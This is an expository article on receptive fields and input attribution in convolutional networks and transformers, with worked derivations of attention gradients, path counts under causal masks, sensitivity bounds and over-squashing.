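# Global receptive fields in transformers and the attribution of outputs to input tokens

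## Receptive fields and what it means to trace an output to its inputs

The receptive field of a unit in a neural network is the part of the input that can affect the unit's value. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current large language models and many image models, receptive fields are global from the first layer, so each internal vector can depend on every piece of the input that the model's rules make available to it. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, each early unit depends only on a small patch. Attribution scores each piece of an input by how much it contributed to an output. Receptive fields matter for attribution because people often interpret a network's internal state by location, taking the vector at a word's position to describe that word, or the vector at an image patch to describe that patch. This is justified when the receptive field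 is small, but not when it is global, because the vector can then depend on distant parts of the input as well.

*Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "receptive field" to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who used it in 1906 for the area of skin that could trigger a scratch reflex in a dog.

### Tokens, layers and hidden vectors

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In a vision transformer, it is a square patch of the image, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide. An image 224 pixels square yields 196 patches if each patch is 16 pixels wide. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and puts out one vector for each position in the sequence. A hidden vector is the vector at one position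 after one layer.

A layer performs two operations, which the textbook chapter *Transformers* describes as mixing tokens and modifying them. Attention does the mixing, by forming weighted sums of vectors from different positions. A small network then modifies each position's vector separately, with no exchange between positions. A residual connection runs past each operation, so that the model adds the result to the old vector and does not overwrite it:

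new vector = old vector + output of the operation

The original token's vector therefore remains as one term in a growing sum. The hidden vector at position 7 is plausibly still about token 7, but the other terms may have come from any position attention reached.

### The theoretical receptive field

A convolutional layer arranges its vectors in a grid called the feature map. It computes each output from a small window of the grid below, using the same weights at every location. The kernel size k is the width of the window, and the stride s is the distance the window moves between neighbouring outputs. The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the set of inputs that the architecture allows to affect it.

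Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate its width by working backwards from a single output unit. Suppose that unit depends on r(l) adjacent units of layer l. The first of these draws on k(l) units of the layer below, and each further one shifts the window by s(l). Adding these up gives the recurrence

r(l−1) = s(l) · r(l) + k(l) − s(l)

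which starts from r(L) = 1 at the last layer, L. Its solution at the input is

r(0) = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) · s(1) · s(2) ⋯ s(l−1)

with the sum running over all layers from 1 to L. For images the same calculation applies to height and width separately.

With 3-by-3 kernels and stride 1, each layer widens the receptive field by one pixel on each side, so L layers cover a square 2L + 1 pixels wide. Two layers cover 5 pixels. The *Transformers* chapter uses this case to explain that no unit in a two-layer network connects to both the first and the seventh input, so the network cannot compare them. Ten layers cover 21 pixels. In a 224-pixel image, a unit at the centre needs 112 layers before its receptive field spans the image, and a unit in one corner needs 223 to reach the opposite corner.

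Practical networks need fewer layers because they use strides above 1. A stride of 2 halves the resolution of the feature map, so each step in any later layer spans twice as many input pixels, and successive strides multiply. If the first five 3-by-3 layers all have stride 2, they cover 63 pixels and each later layer adds 64, so eight layers are enough instead of 112. Pooling layers, which summarise a small window by its maximum or average, enter the formula in the same way. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has thirteen 3-by-3 convolutions, which alone would cover 27 pixels. Its five pooling layers, each with width and stride 2, raise this to 212.

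Many convolutional networks also have residual connections, which create routes of different lengths from input to output. If the routes line up spatially, Araujo and colleagues take the field of the widest route as the receptive field. A residual connection does not widen the field, since it only lets information skip a window, but it does change what a vector contains. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) points out that a layer in such a network combines information from a range of field sizes, from the narrowest route to the widest.

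By this arithmetic, the receptive fields of modern networks outgrew their inputs some time ago. The usual input is 224 pixels wide. In the implementations that Araujo and colleagues analysed, ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, has a receptive field of 483 pixels, and ResNet-101 has one of 1,027.

### The effective receptive field

A theoretical field includes a pixel at its edge on the same terms as a pixel at its centre, although their influence can differ by orders of magnitude. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence with the partial derivative

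∂y(0,0) / ∂x(i,j)

which is the rate at which the central output unit y(0,0) changes as the input pixel x(i,j) changes slightly. They defined the effective receptive field as the region containing every pixel with a non-negligible impact on the unit. To get the derivative for all pixels at once, they set the gradient to 1 at the central output unit and to 0 at every other, then ran backpropagation, the procedure that carries derivatives from a network's output back to its input. The result generally depends on the image as well as the weights, so they averaged over inputs.

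The shape of this field follows from the number of routes from each input to the output unit. Take a one-dimensional network with no nonlinearities and kernels of width three, with every weight equal to one. After one layer, three inputs have one route each, so they have equal influence. A second layer convolves these counts with the kernel again and gives 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. After ten layers, each outermost input has one route and the central input has 8,953.

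Luo and colleagues turned this observation into a limit theorem. If the kernel's weights are positive and sum to 1, they behave like the probabilities of a random step. The influence of the input at offset t then equals the probability that n independent steps, one per layer, add up to t. By the central limit theorem that distribution approaches a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, as n grows. The variance of n steps is n times the variance of one, so the width of the bell grows with √n. For equal weights its standard deviation is

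√( n (k² − 1) / 12 )

With kernels of width three, the standard deviation of the influence along one axis is about 2.6 pixels after 10 layers and 8.6 pixels after 112. About 95 percent of the influence along that axis lies within two standard deviations of the centre, a span of roughly 10 pixels out of a possible 21 in the shallower network and 35 out of 225 in the deeper one. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the depth n and the effective field only in proportion to √n, so the effective field's share of the theoretical field shrinks as 1/√n.

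The derivation assumes that all layers use the same kernel weights. For random weights centred on zero, the argument applies to the variance of the gradient, not the gradient, and the common ReLU nonlinearity requires a further independence assumption. The rule held fairly well in artificial networks. On logarithmic axes, the effective field grew with a slope of 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5, and its share fell with a slope of −0.43, compared with a predicted −0.5.

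Training can enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network with a theoretical field of 505 pixels to segment street scenes, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) later fitted Gaussians to the effective fields of networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their ResNet-50 has a smaller theoretical field than the one above because the two versions differ in detail.

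| Network | Theoretical field (pixels) | Horizontal standard deviation of effective field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 |

The last three networks differ mainly in depth, yet the effective field does not grow across them, which contradicts the square-root rule. Image size may be part of the reason, since a bell-shaped field with a standard deviation of 60 pixels already fills most of a 224-pixel frame. But *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports a similar lack of growth on images 1,024 pixels wide. Half of the influence on ResNet-101's central unit came from 3.2 percent of the image area, compared with 3.9 percent for ResNet-152 and 43.2 percent for a network with kernels up to 31 pixels wide. The exact growth law has therefore held up less well in trained networks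 than the finding that deep stacks of small kernels use a small, central part of their theoretical field.

### Three questions about influence

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from its input features. For a transformer, the features are tokens, so attribution gives each token a score. One can score the inputs to a hidden vector in the same way. Related work also uses "attribution" for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples or internal components, which are separate problems.

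Three questions tend to run together under this heading:

- Which inputs could affect this vector or output? The architecture settles this, and the theoretical receptive field is the answer.
- Which inputs do affect it, in this trained model and on this particular input? Answering this takes measurement, by gradients or by changing the input and running the model again.
- Which input tokens deserve the credit for the output, and in what shares? Here measurement alone is not enough, because someone must also choose a rule for dividing the credit.

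A toy model shows how being connected to an output differs from affecting it and from getting credit for it. The model's output is max(a, b) + w·c, where training has set the weight w to zero, and a, b and c all equal 1. The architecture connects all three inputs to the output, so all three could affect it, but in the trained model c has no effect. Setting either a or b to zero also changes nothing, because the other keeps the maximum at 1, but setting both to zero drops the output from 1 to 0. A method that removes inputs one at a time would therefore give a and b no credit, while a method that shares their joint effect equally would give each one half, and both would describe the model's behaviour correctly.

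An input that could influence an output may have no actual influence on it. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) tested models that predict a function's value from a few observed points. On a sawtooth signal, five of the models learned to predict the average of the data whatever the observations were, and their gradients with respect to the inputs were zero. Effective receptive fields are usually averaged over many images, so they can hide the influence of a pixel that matters little on average but decides the output for one image.

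The credit a token receives depends on further choices. To measure a token's contribution, a method must define what replaces the token when it is absent, such as a blank, an average value, or a sample of what else could have appeared there. Sarpong and Commey list five such choices across the main families of methods and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. These choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A credit score also may not match a measured effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, a popular credit-sharing method, to features inside a network and found that its rankings disagreed with the features' measured causal effects.

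### When location identifies the source

In the early layers of a convolutional network, the theoretical receptive field greatly narrows down where a signal came from. A unit after three 3-by-3 layers depends on a 7-by-7 square, or 49 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. If the unit responds strongly, the cause lies inside that square. We can therefore rule out 99.9 percent of the image from the architecture alone, but we can't tell which of the 49 pixels mattered.

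Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, kept this property all the way to the output. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 kernels with 1-by-1 kernels, which do not enlarge the receptive field, and so limited it to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network scores each patch for every class and averages these scores over the image. Because the last steps are linear, each class score is an exact sum of contributions from patches. The version with 33-pixel patches placed the correct class among its top five guesses 87.6 percent of the time. The patch scores also showed that the network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the photograph. The attribution is exact only down to the level of patches, because the network is still nonlinear within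 each one.

In an ordinary deep network, a unit's receptive field can cover the whole input. In the ResNet-50 that Araujo and colleagues analysed, this is true of every unit in the final 7-by-7 feature map, including those at the corners. Any pixel in the 224-by-224 image could therefore have affected the units at any of the 49 locations. Class activation maps, a popular family of visual explanations, nevertheless score the locations of such a feature map and stretch the scores over the image, as if each location stood for the pixels beneath it.

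Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, checked that assumption by altering an image step by step until the activation at one location fell towards zero, then recording which pixels had changed. In ResNet-101, some locations depended on a compact part of the object, such as a bear's ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In two deep face-recognition networks, locations along the top edge of the map depended on the centre of the face. These examples come from a few images and do not measure how often the alignment fails, but they show that it is not dependable. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) examined networks that provably could not use part of the image and found that several CAM-based methods highlighted that part anyway.

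In deep convolutional networks, a unit's location is a reasonable first guess at which inputs influenced it, though the guess needs checking. The effective field usually peaks near the unit's own place in the image because influence travels through neighbouring windows, and inputs at the centre have the most routes to the unit. A single attention layer, by contrast, can pass information between the two ends of a sequence as directly as between neighbours, so a transformer has no early layers in which the architecture alone narrows down the source. Any tendency for a vector to reflect its own token must therefore have another cause. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) shows an example in one vision transformer, whose field is global but centred.

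## How one attention layer connects every output to every input

A self-attention layer updates the vector at each position with a weighted average of information from every position the attention mask allows. It computes the weights from the input, whereas a convolution has a fixed window and fixed weights. An input token can therefore affect an output by supplying content to the average or by changing how much weight the tokens receive.

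### Inside an attention head

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. The standard formula for a head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Let x(j) be the vector at position j as it enters the head. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices, WQ, WK and WV, to get three shorter vectors:

query(j) = WQ x(j)
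key(j) = WK x(j)
value(j) = WV x(j)

The names come from databases, as the chapter *Transformers* explains: a query that matches a cell's key retrieves the cell's value. In attention the match is a matter of degree. To compute the output at position i, the head compares that position's query with the key at each position j and gives the pair a score:

score(i,j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d

The dot is the dot product, which grows as the two vectors point in more similar directions, and d is the number of entries in a key. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so dividing it by √d brings the variance back to 1.

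The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

A(i,j) = exp(score(i,j)) / Σ exp(score(i,m))

The sum runs over every position m that position i may attend to. The head uses these weights to average the values:

z(i) = Σ A(i,j) value(j)

Finally, an output matrix WO maps z(i) back to the full width of a hidden vector. The layer sums the results of all its heads, and the residual connection adds this sum to the vector already at position i.

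In the original transformer, a hidden vector had 512 entries, and each of the eight heads used queries, keys and values with 64 entries. A matrix that turns 512 numbers into 64 sends at least 448 independent directions to zero, so a single head copies only part of what a token's vector contains.

### A global receptive field after one layer

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax gives every permitted position a positive weight. Even a position whose score is 10 points below the highest gets 0.000045 times the highest weight. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, use this positivity in a proof about attention weights. They describe self-attention as a non-local operator because any position can attend to any other, at any distance, in every layer. The theoretical receptive field of each output is therefore the whole permitted sequence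 after a single layer. In a vision transformer with 196 patches, one layer links all 38,416 pairs of input and output positions, whereas a 3-by-3 convolution on the same 14-by-14 grid links 1,600.

The rest of the layer works on each position separately. This includes the feed-forward network, a small network after attention, and normalisation, which rescales a vector using only that vector's own entries. The query, key and value matrices also act on one vector at a time, and the *Transformers* chapter shows that all these matrix multiplications are convolutions with a kernel of size 1. Without attention layers, a hidden vector at any depth would depend only on its own token.

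The feed-forward network still complicates attribution. Chowdhury (2026) points out in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the network's input vector already contains what attention added. Because the network is nonlinear, its output is generally not the sum of separate contributions from each source token.

### The value route and the score route

The derivative of z(i) with respect to x(j) describes how the head's output at position i responds to a small change in the vector at position j. When i and j are different positions, a change in x(j) alters both value(j) and key(j), and the change in key(j) changes the score.

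The effect through the value is simple, because value(j) enters the average with weight A(i,j). The effect through the score takes another step, since raising one score changes every weight. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) gives the two derivatives:

∂A(i,j) / ∂score(i,j) = A(i,j) (1 − A(i,j))
∂A(i,m) / ∂score(i,j) = −A(i,m) A(i,j), for any other position m

The weight on j rises, and all the others fall in proportion to their size. Multiplying each change by the corresponding value and adding up gives

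∂z(i) / ∂score(i,j) = A(i,j) (value(j) − z(i))

Giving a token more weight thus pulls the output towards that token's value. If the value already equals the output, the pull is zero. Since the score changes with x(j) at the rate query(i)ᵀ WK / √d, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, the full derivative is

∂z(i) / ∂x(j) = A(i,j) WV + A(i,j) (value(j) − z(i)) query(i)ᵀ WK / √d

*AlphaToken* (2026), a method for choosing which tokens a model should train on, derives the same closed form. The term with WV is the value route, through which the head copies the token's content into the output, and the term with WK is the score route, through which the token changes the weights of all tokens. Chowdhury makes the same split between a value pathway and a score pathway, and *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) makes it between a value path and a weight path.

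When i and j are the same position, x(i) also determines the query, so the score route gains an extra term:

Σ A(i,m) (value(m) − z(i)) key(m)ᵀ WQ / √d

*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) identifies this as an attention-weighted covariance. This covariance is large when the tokens that position i attends to differ widely and their keys vary together with their values. A small change in the query then shifts weight between tokens with very different content.

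### An example with three tokens

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 and scalar values 1, 0 and 4.

| Token | Score | Value | Attention weight | Weight × value | Change in output per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 | −0.017 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | −0.251 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.090 | 0.360 | +0.268 |

The output is 0.665 + 0 + 0.360 = 1.025. If the second token's score rises from 1 to 3 and the other scores and all the values stay the same, the weights become 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035, and the output falls to 0.400. Changing the second token's score cuts the output by 61 percent, even though that token's value is 0 throughout.

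A method that counts only copied content gives the second token a contribution of 0 before and after the change. The first token's contribution falls from 0.665 to 0.259 and the third's from 0.360 to 0.140, although neither token changed. This breakdown correctly describes what each output is made of, but it does not show which token caused the outputs to differ. Some attribution methods deliberately work this way, holding the attention weights fixed.

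A token's key can change while its value stays the same, because the two come from different matrices, WK and WV. Changing the token's vector along any of the 448 directions that WV sends to zero does not affect the value, but it may well change the key.

The last column of the table comes from the formula A(i,j) (value(j) − z(i)). Token 1 has by far the largest attention weight, but a small change in its score barely moves the output because its value of 1 is close to the output of 1.025. Token 3 has the largest effect despite having the smallest weight. The column adds up to zero because raising all the scores equally doesn't change the weights. These derivatives are accurate only for small changes. For example, multiplying −0.251 by 2 predicts a drop of 0.502, but the actual drop is 0.625.

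In trained models, some tokens also receive much of the attention weight but contribute little content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google language model. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker that opens the sequence, whose value vector is the smallest of those the paper plots. This keeps the head's output small, so the marker affects the output mainly by taking weight away from other tokens.

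### When the score route is large

An input's influence on the output through the attention scores has no fixed limit. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the derivative of dot-product attention is unbounded, using a case in which one position's vector is zero. That position's query is then also zero, so its scores are all equal and it attends uniformly to every token. A slight change to the vector shifts weight towards some tokens and away from others, and the effect on the output grows with the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper bound.

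At the other extreme, the score route can vanish. It contains the factors A(i,j), which is small for a token with almost no weight, and value(j) − z(i), which is close to zero for a token with nearly all the weight because the output nearly equals that token's value. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) studies the case where all the input vectors are scaled up together. In the limit, for typical inputs, each position attends to a single token and the derivative reduces to the value route. This result does not apply to the unbounded case, because a zero vector stays zero under any scaling.

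*AlphaToken* justifies leaving the score route out of its calculations by citing this shrinkage and the factor of 1/√d, which the score route carries and the value route lacks. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the factor reliably damps only changes to the key in directions other than the query's, such as random ones. If the entries of a query have variance 1, the query's length is about √d, so moving the key by one unit in the query's direction still changes the score by about 1. Barbero and colleagues also leave the score route out of their formula for how sensitive one position is to another, to keep the result easy to interpret.

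In an untrained network, the query and key matrices are random, attention is close to uniform, and Chowdhury argues that the score route is negligible. When Chowdhury trained a 24-layer language model from scratch, sharp peaks in the influence of particular positions appeared within about 50 steps. Chowdhury attributes them to the score route becoming active, but the measurement covered the whole derivative. Training also changes the attention weights that scale the value route, so the experiment doesn't show how much each route contributed.

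### Path length

Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer by the longest path a signal must take between two positions, counted in steps of computation. They expected shorter paths to make long-range dependencies easier to learn. For a sequence of n positions, self-attention has a constant path length because one layer connects every pair. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one position at a time, needs a number of steps proportional to n. A stack of convolutions with kernels of width k needs on the order of n/k layers, or logₖ n if the kernels are dilated, meaning they skip positions to span a wider range.

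Self-attention can connect the two ends of a 1,024-position sequence in one layer. Ordinary convolutions with kernels of width three need 1,023 layers, and dilated kernels of the same width need seven if their gaps triple from layer to layer.

This short path has two drawbacks. First, each head must score every pair of positions, which means more than a million scores for only 1,024 positions. For very long sequences, Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting each position to a neighbourhood of size r, as sliding-window attention now does, but this lengthens the longest path to about n/r. Second, each head returns one average, which blurs the details of individual tokens. Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads partly to counteract this. Path length also doesn't measure how strongly two positions are connected, since a token with a weight of 0.000045 is one step away, just like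 a token with a weight of 0.9.

### Convolution as a special case of attention

Convolution and attention can both be written in the form

output(i) = Σ M(i,j) x(j)

where M(i,j) is the matrix that connects input position j to output position i. In a convolution, M(i,j) depends only on the offset between the two positions, and it is zero outside the window. In an attention layer it is a sum over heads, in which each head contributes its own fixed matrix, WO WV, multiplied by its attention weight A(i,j). The window has gone, and the connection between two positions depends on what they contain. Andreoli (2019), in *Convolution, attention and structure embedding*, accordingly describes attention as convolution whose structure is adaptive and learned, where an ordinary convolution has its structure given in advance.

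Attention on its own does not account for the distance between tokens. Without a mask, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Transformers therefore use positional encodings, which are numbers that indicate each token's position. These are either added to the token vectors or included in the calculation of the attention scores. With them, a head can learn to give more weight to nearby tokens.

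Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that it can go all the way to a convolution. They assigned each head one offset, such as "one pixel to the left", and let the score depend only on relative position:

score = −α × (squared distance from the assigned offset)

As α grows, the head's weight on the pixel at that offset approaches 1 and every other weight approaches 0. Nine heads can then select the nine pixels of a 3-by-3 window, while their value and output matrices act as the kernel. K² heads can express any K-by-K convolution, provided each head is wide enough. The match is exact only as α goes to infinity, but a finite α is enough on a real computer because tiny weights round to zero. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extended the result from pixels to patches and proved that fewer heads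 are not enough. With patches 16 pixels wide, nine heads cover kernels up to 33 pixels wide.

Cordonnier and colleagues tested whether networks that can express a convolution learn one in practice. They trained networks with six attention layers and nine heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one version, training adjusted the centre and sharpness of each head's attention. After training, the heads in the first two layers concentrated on nearby pixels, while deeper heads also attended to more distant ones. This version classified 93.8 percent of test images correctly, the same as the convolutional network ResNet-18. However, each head's centre started close to the pixel whose output it was computing, which favoured local attention.

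Better evidence comes from a version that learned its positional encoding from random starting vectors. Some heads in its first two layers, and a few in the third, still learned to attend to single pixels at a fixed offset, while others learned long-range patterns. When the attention scores also depended on image content, some heads in the second and third layers still attended at a fixed offset. These versions were less accurate, at 91.8 percent with learned positions and 87.1 percent with content added.

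Designers can also build in a tendency toward local attention at the start of training. *ConViT* (2021) typically uses ten attention layers that can begin training as convolutions, followed by two ordinary ones. The architecture does not force attention to stay local, so researchers have to measure a particular head to find out whether it is local.

### Limits of a global receptive field

Most language models use a causal mask, which allows a position to attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. A later token therefore contributes nothing to an earlier position's weighted sum or to the total that normalises its weights. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the mask leaves 524,800 of the 1,048,576 pairs of positions.

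Stacking layers doesn't loosen this restriction, since every layer passes information only from earlier positions to later ones. The vector at the first position cannot depend on any other token. In "the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" is the same at every layer as it would be in "the bank of England", because the words that settle the meaning come later. Only the last position has the whole sequence in its receptive field. Language models predict the next token from that position, so the prediction can depend on the entire prompt. Vision transformers usually have no causal mask, and neither does BERT, the language model that Brunner and colleagues studied. In these models every position has a global receptive field.

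The mask's zeros hold for every input, but other attention weights are zero only for some inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight rounds to exactly zero if its score is about 104 below the highest, and in half precision, a common 16-bit format, a gap of about 17 is enough. Some variants of attention replace softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. In both cases, a small change to such a token has no effect through that head, but a larger change could raise its score enough to make its weight nonzero. The token is therefore still in the theoretical receptive field, even though it is outside the effective one for that input.

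An output's dependence on a token can also disappear while the token's attention weight is well above zero. One head may add what another subtracts, or the value and score routes within a single head may cancel. In the three-token example, suppose that a small increase in the second token's input raises its value by the same amount and its score by 0.975 times that amount. The output then rises by 0.245 per unit of input through the value route and falls by 0.245 through the score route, so the derivative is zero even though the token receives almost a quarter of the attention.

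## How influence spreads and fades through stacked layers

Language models stack dozens of attention layers, so information from a token can reach an output directly or through the hidden vectors at other positions. The token's total influence is a sum over all these routes, and its size depends on the number of routes, the attention weights along them and the residual connections.

### The sum over paths

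Let v(i,l) be the hidden vector at position i after layer l, and let v(i,0) be the starting vector of token i. Write J(l; j,i) for the one-layer derivative, the rate at which v(j,l) changes with v(i,l−1). In a two-layer model, a change to token i alters the vectors at various positions k after the first layer, and each of these alters the vector at position n after the second. The chain rule adds up the effects:

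∂v(n,2) / ∂v(i,0) = Σ J(2; n,k) J(1; k,i)

The sum runs over every position k. With L layers it runs over every choice of L − 1 intermediate positions:

∂v(n,L) / ∂v(i,0) = Σ J(L; n,k(L−1)) ⋯ J(2; k(2),k(1)) J(1; k(1),i)

Each term corresponds to one path, a list of positions that starts at i, ends at n and has one step per layer. A step either stays at the same position or moves to another. The residual connection adds an identity matrix to J(l; j,j), so information can stay at position j for a layer without passing through attention.

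If we set aside the feed-forward networks and the value matrices, a layer with attention weights A acts as I + A, where I is the identity. Two layers then give

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

The term I stands for the token's own vector, carried unchanged through both layers. A₁ and A₂ stand for information that passes through attention in one layer and along the residual connection in the other. A₂A₁ stands for information that passes through attention twice. Twelve layers give 4,096 such terms, and only one of them uses the residual connection in every layer.

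No single attention map can represent this sum, because each map holds the weights for only one step. Suppose position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, and position 3 gives position 2 a weight of 0.9 in the second. In both layers, position 3 gives position 1 a weight of 0.05. Token 1 therefore looks unimportant to position 3 in both maps, yet the path from 1 through 2 to 3 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The 0.9 in the second map applies to the whole vector at position 2, which by then mixes information from more than one token.

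Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the indirect paths between two tokens their runway. They point out that a position's own attention weights control how much it takes from a source directly, but cannot separately adjust what arrives from that source inside other vectors. Averaging attention maps across layers doesn't capture these indirect paths, because the weight of each path is the product of the attention weights along it. Attention rollout, covered later, multiplies the maps but leaves out the value matrices that transform the content at each step.

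### Counting the paths

Because a causal mask lets information move only forwards, a path from token i to position n must advance n − i places in total. It can divide these places among the L layers in any way. The number of paths is therefore the binomial coefficient

C(n − i + L − 1, n − i)

With a causal mask, there are C(20, 9), or 167,960, paths from token 1 to position 10 through 12 layers. There is only one path from token 10 to position 10, which stays at that position in every layer. Without a mask, every token in a ten-token sequence would have 10¹¹ paths to every position, so early tokens have more paths because of the mask.

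These numbers count only the sequences of positions that information can pass through. At each layer of a model with 12 heads, information can stay in place in 13 ways, through the residual connection or through any head's attention to its own position. Over 12 layers, the single path from token 10 to itself therefore contains 13¹² routes, about 23 trillion. The counts also don't measure how much each path carries, so the table below adds weights for a simple case in which every position attends uniformly to itself and all earlier positions, and each new vector is half residual and half attention output.

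| Starting token | Paths to position 10 in 12 layers | Share of the weight at position 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167,960 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 75,582 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 4,368 | 0.7% |
| 9 | 12 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.08% |

Without the mask, the same rule would give each of the ten tokens about 10 percent.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every layer has the same attention weights and each position after the first attends to at least two positions, the output depends only on the first token in the limit of infinitely many layers. The proof also assumes convenient fixed values for the effect of normalisation. The result holds because each step on a path traced backwards from the output either stays at the same position or moves to an earlier one, and no step leads away from position 1. Barbero and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate case that many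 mechanisms prevent in practice. Trained attention is far from uniform, so the table shows only the direction in which the causal mask shifts influence.

### Bounds on sensitivity

The path sum multiplies large matrices, which makes it hard to interpret. Barbero and colleagues simplified it in 2024 by replacing each matrix with its norm, a single number that limits how far the matrix can stretch a small change. For a model with one head per layer they obtained

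‖∂y(n) / ∂v(i,0)‖ ≤ C · Σ a(L; n,k(L−1)) ⋯ a(1; k(1),i)

Here y(n) is the normalised final vector at position n, and the sum runs over all causal paths. Each step has the weight

a(l; j,i) = A(l; j,i) / β + δ(j,i)

where A is the attention weight, β is a constant that stands for the effect of normalisation, and δ(j,i) is 1 when the step stays in place and 0 otherwise. The term δ is the residual connection. The constant C collects the effects of the feed-forward networks and the remaining normalisation.

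The 2025 version by Barbero and colleagues allows several heads and leaves normalisation out:

‖∂v(n,L) / ∂v(i,0)‖ ≤ C^L · Σ a(L; n,k(L−1)) ⋯ a(1; k(1),i)

a(l; j,i) = Σ A(l,h; j,i) + δ(j,i)

The sum in the second line is over the heads h, and C is now the largest stretching factor of any layer. The printed theorem has δ/H instead of δ, where H is the number of heads, but its proof adds δ/H once per head, which gives δ.

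Both derivations treat the attention weights as fixed. They do not take derivatives through the softmax, so they leave out influence through the attention scores, which has no general upper limit. The formulas therefore bound only the influence through copied content, and a model's full sensitivity can exceed them. Barbero and colleagues say that the simplification is not strictly necessary and that a fuller derivation, which they did not carry out, would still make influence depend on a token's position and on the attention weights.

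The bounds can also be far too high, because every term in them is positive, whereas the contributions of real paths can cancel. The constants compound across layers too, so if C is 2, C^L exceeds four billion in a 32-layer model. The formulas are more useful for comparing tokens within one model, since only the path sums differ between tokens, but they still compare only upper limits on influence.

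### Over-squashing and rank collapse

Graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph, have the same path structure, and much of the vocabulary comes from research on them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (Lee, 2025) describes over-squashing as the compression of too much information into vectors of fixed size, so that some of it is distorted or lost. In a causal language model, the next-token prediction depends on one final vector, which is the same size whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. The usual sign of over-squashing is a very small derivative of the final vector with respect to some token.

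Barbero and colleagues looked for such losses in Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. They gave it long strings of ones with a single zero at the beginning or the end, and asked for the first or last digit. The model found the zero more easily at the beginning. When the zero came last, the model began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. This fits the path count, since the last token has only one path to the final vector. But a hint that the digit was not necessarily a one helped a good deal, so at least some information about the final zero had survived.

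Barbero and colleagues describe another kind of loss, which they call representational collapse. They prove that if a prompt's last token is repeated, the final vectors of the original and extended prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow, provided that the effect of the positional encoding fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors approached the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart, so long runs of identical tokens are close to a worst case.

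Language models often retrieve facts better from the start or end of a long prompt than from the middle. Barbero and colleagues explain the advantage of the start by the larger number of paths from early tokens to the output. Tokens near the end have the fewest paths, so the researchers attribute their advantage to a preference for recent tokens that models learn in training.

Rank collapse concerns the similarity of vectors at different positions. Repeated averaging makes them alike, and collapse means that all of them have come within some small distance Δ of their common mean:

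‖V − mean(V)‖ < Δ

In rank collapse, a transformer's hidden vectors become almost equal, so the distance between V and mean(V) approaches zero. V is the matrix of all hidden vectors after the last layer, and mean(V) is the same matrix with every row replaced by the average row. In transformers without residual connections or nonlinearities, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. Barbero and colleagues note that the name is imprecise, because the matrix can keep its full rank while its rows are almost equal.

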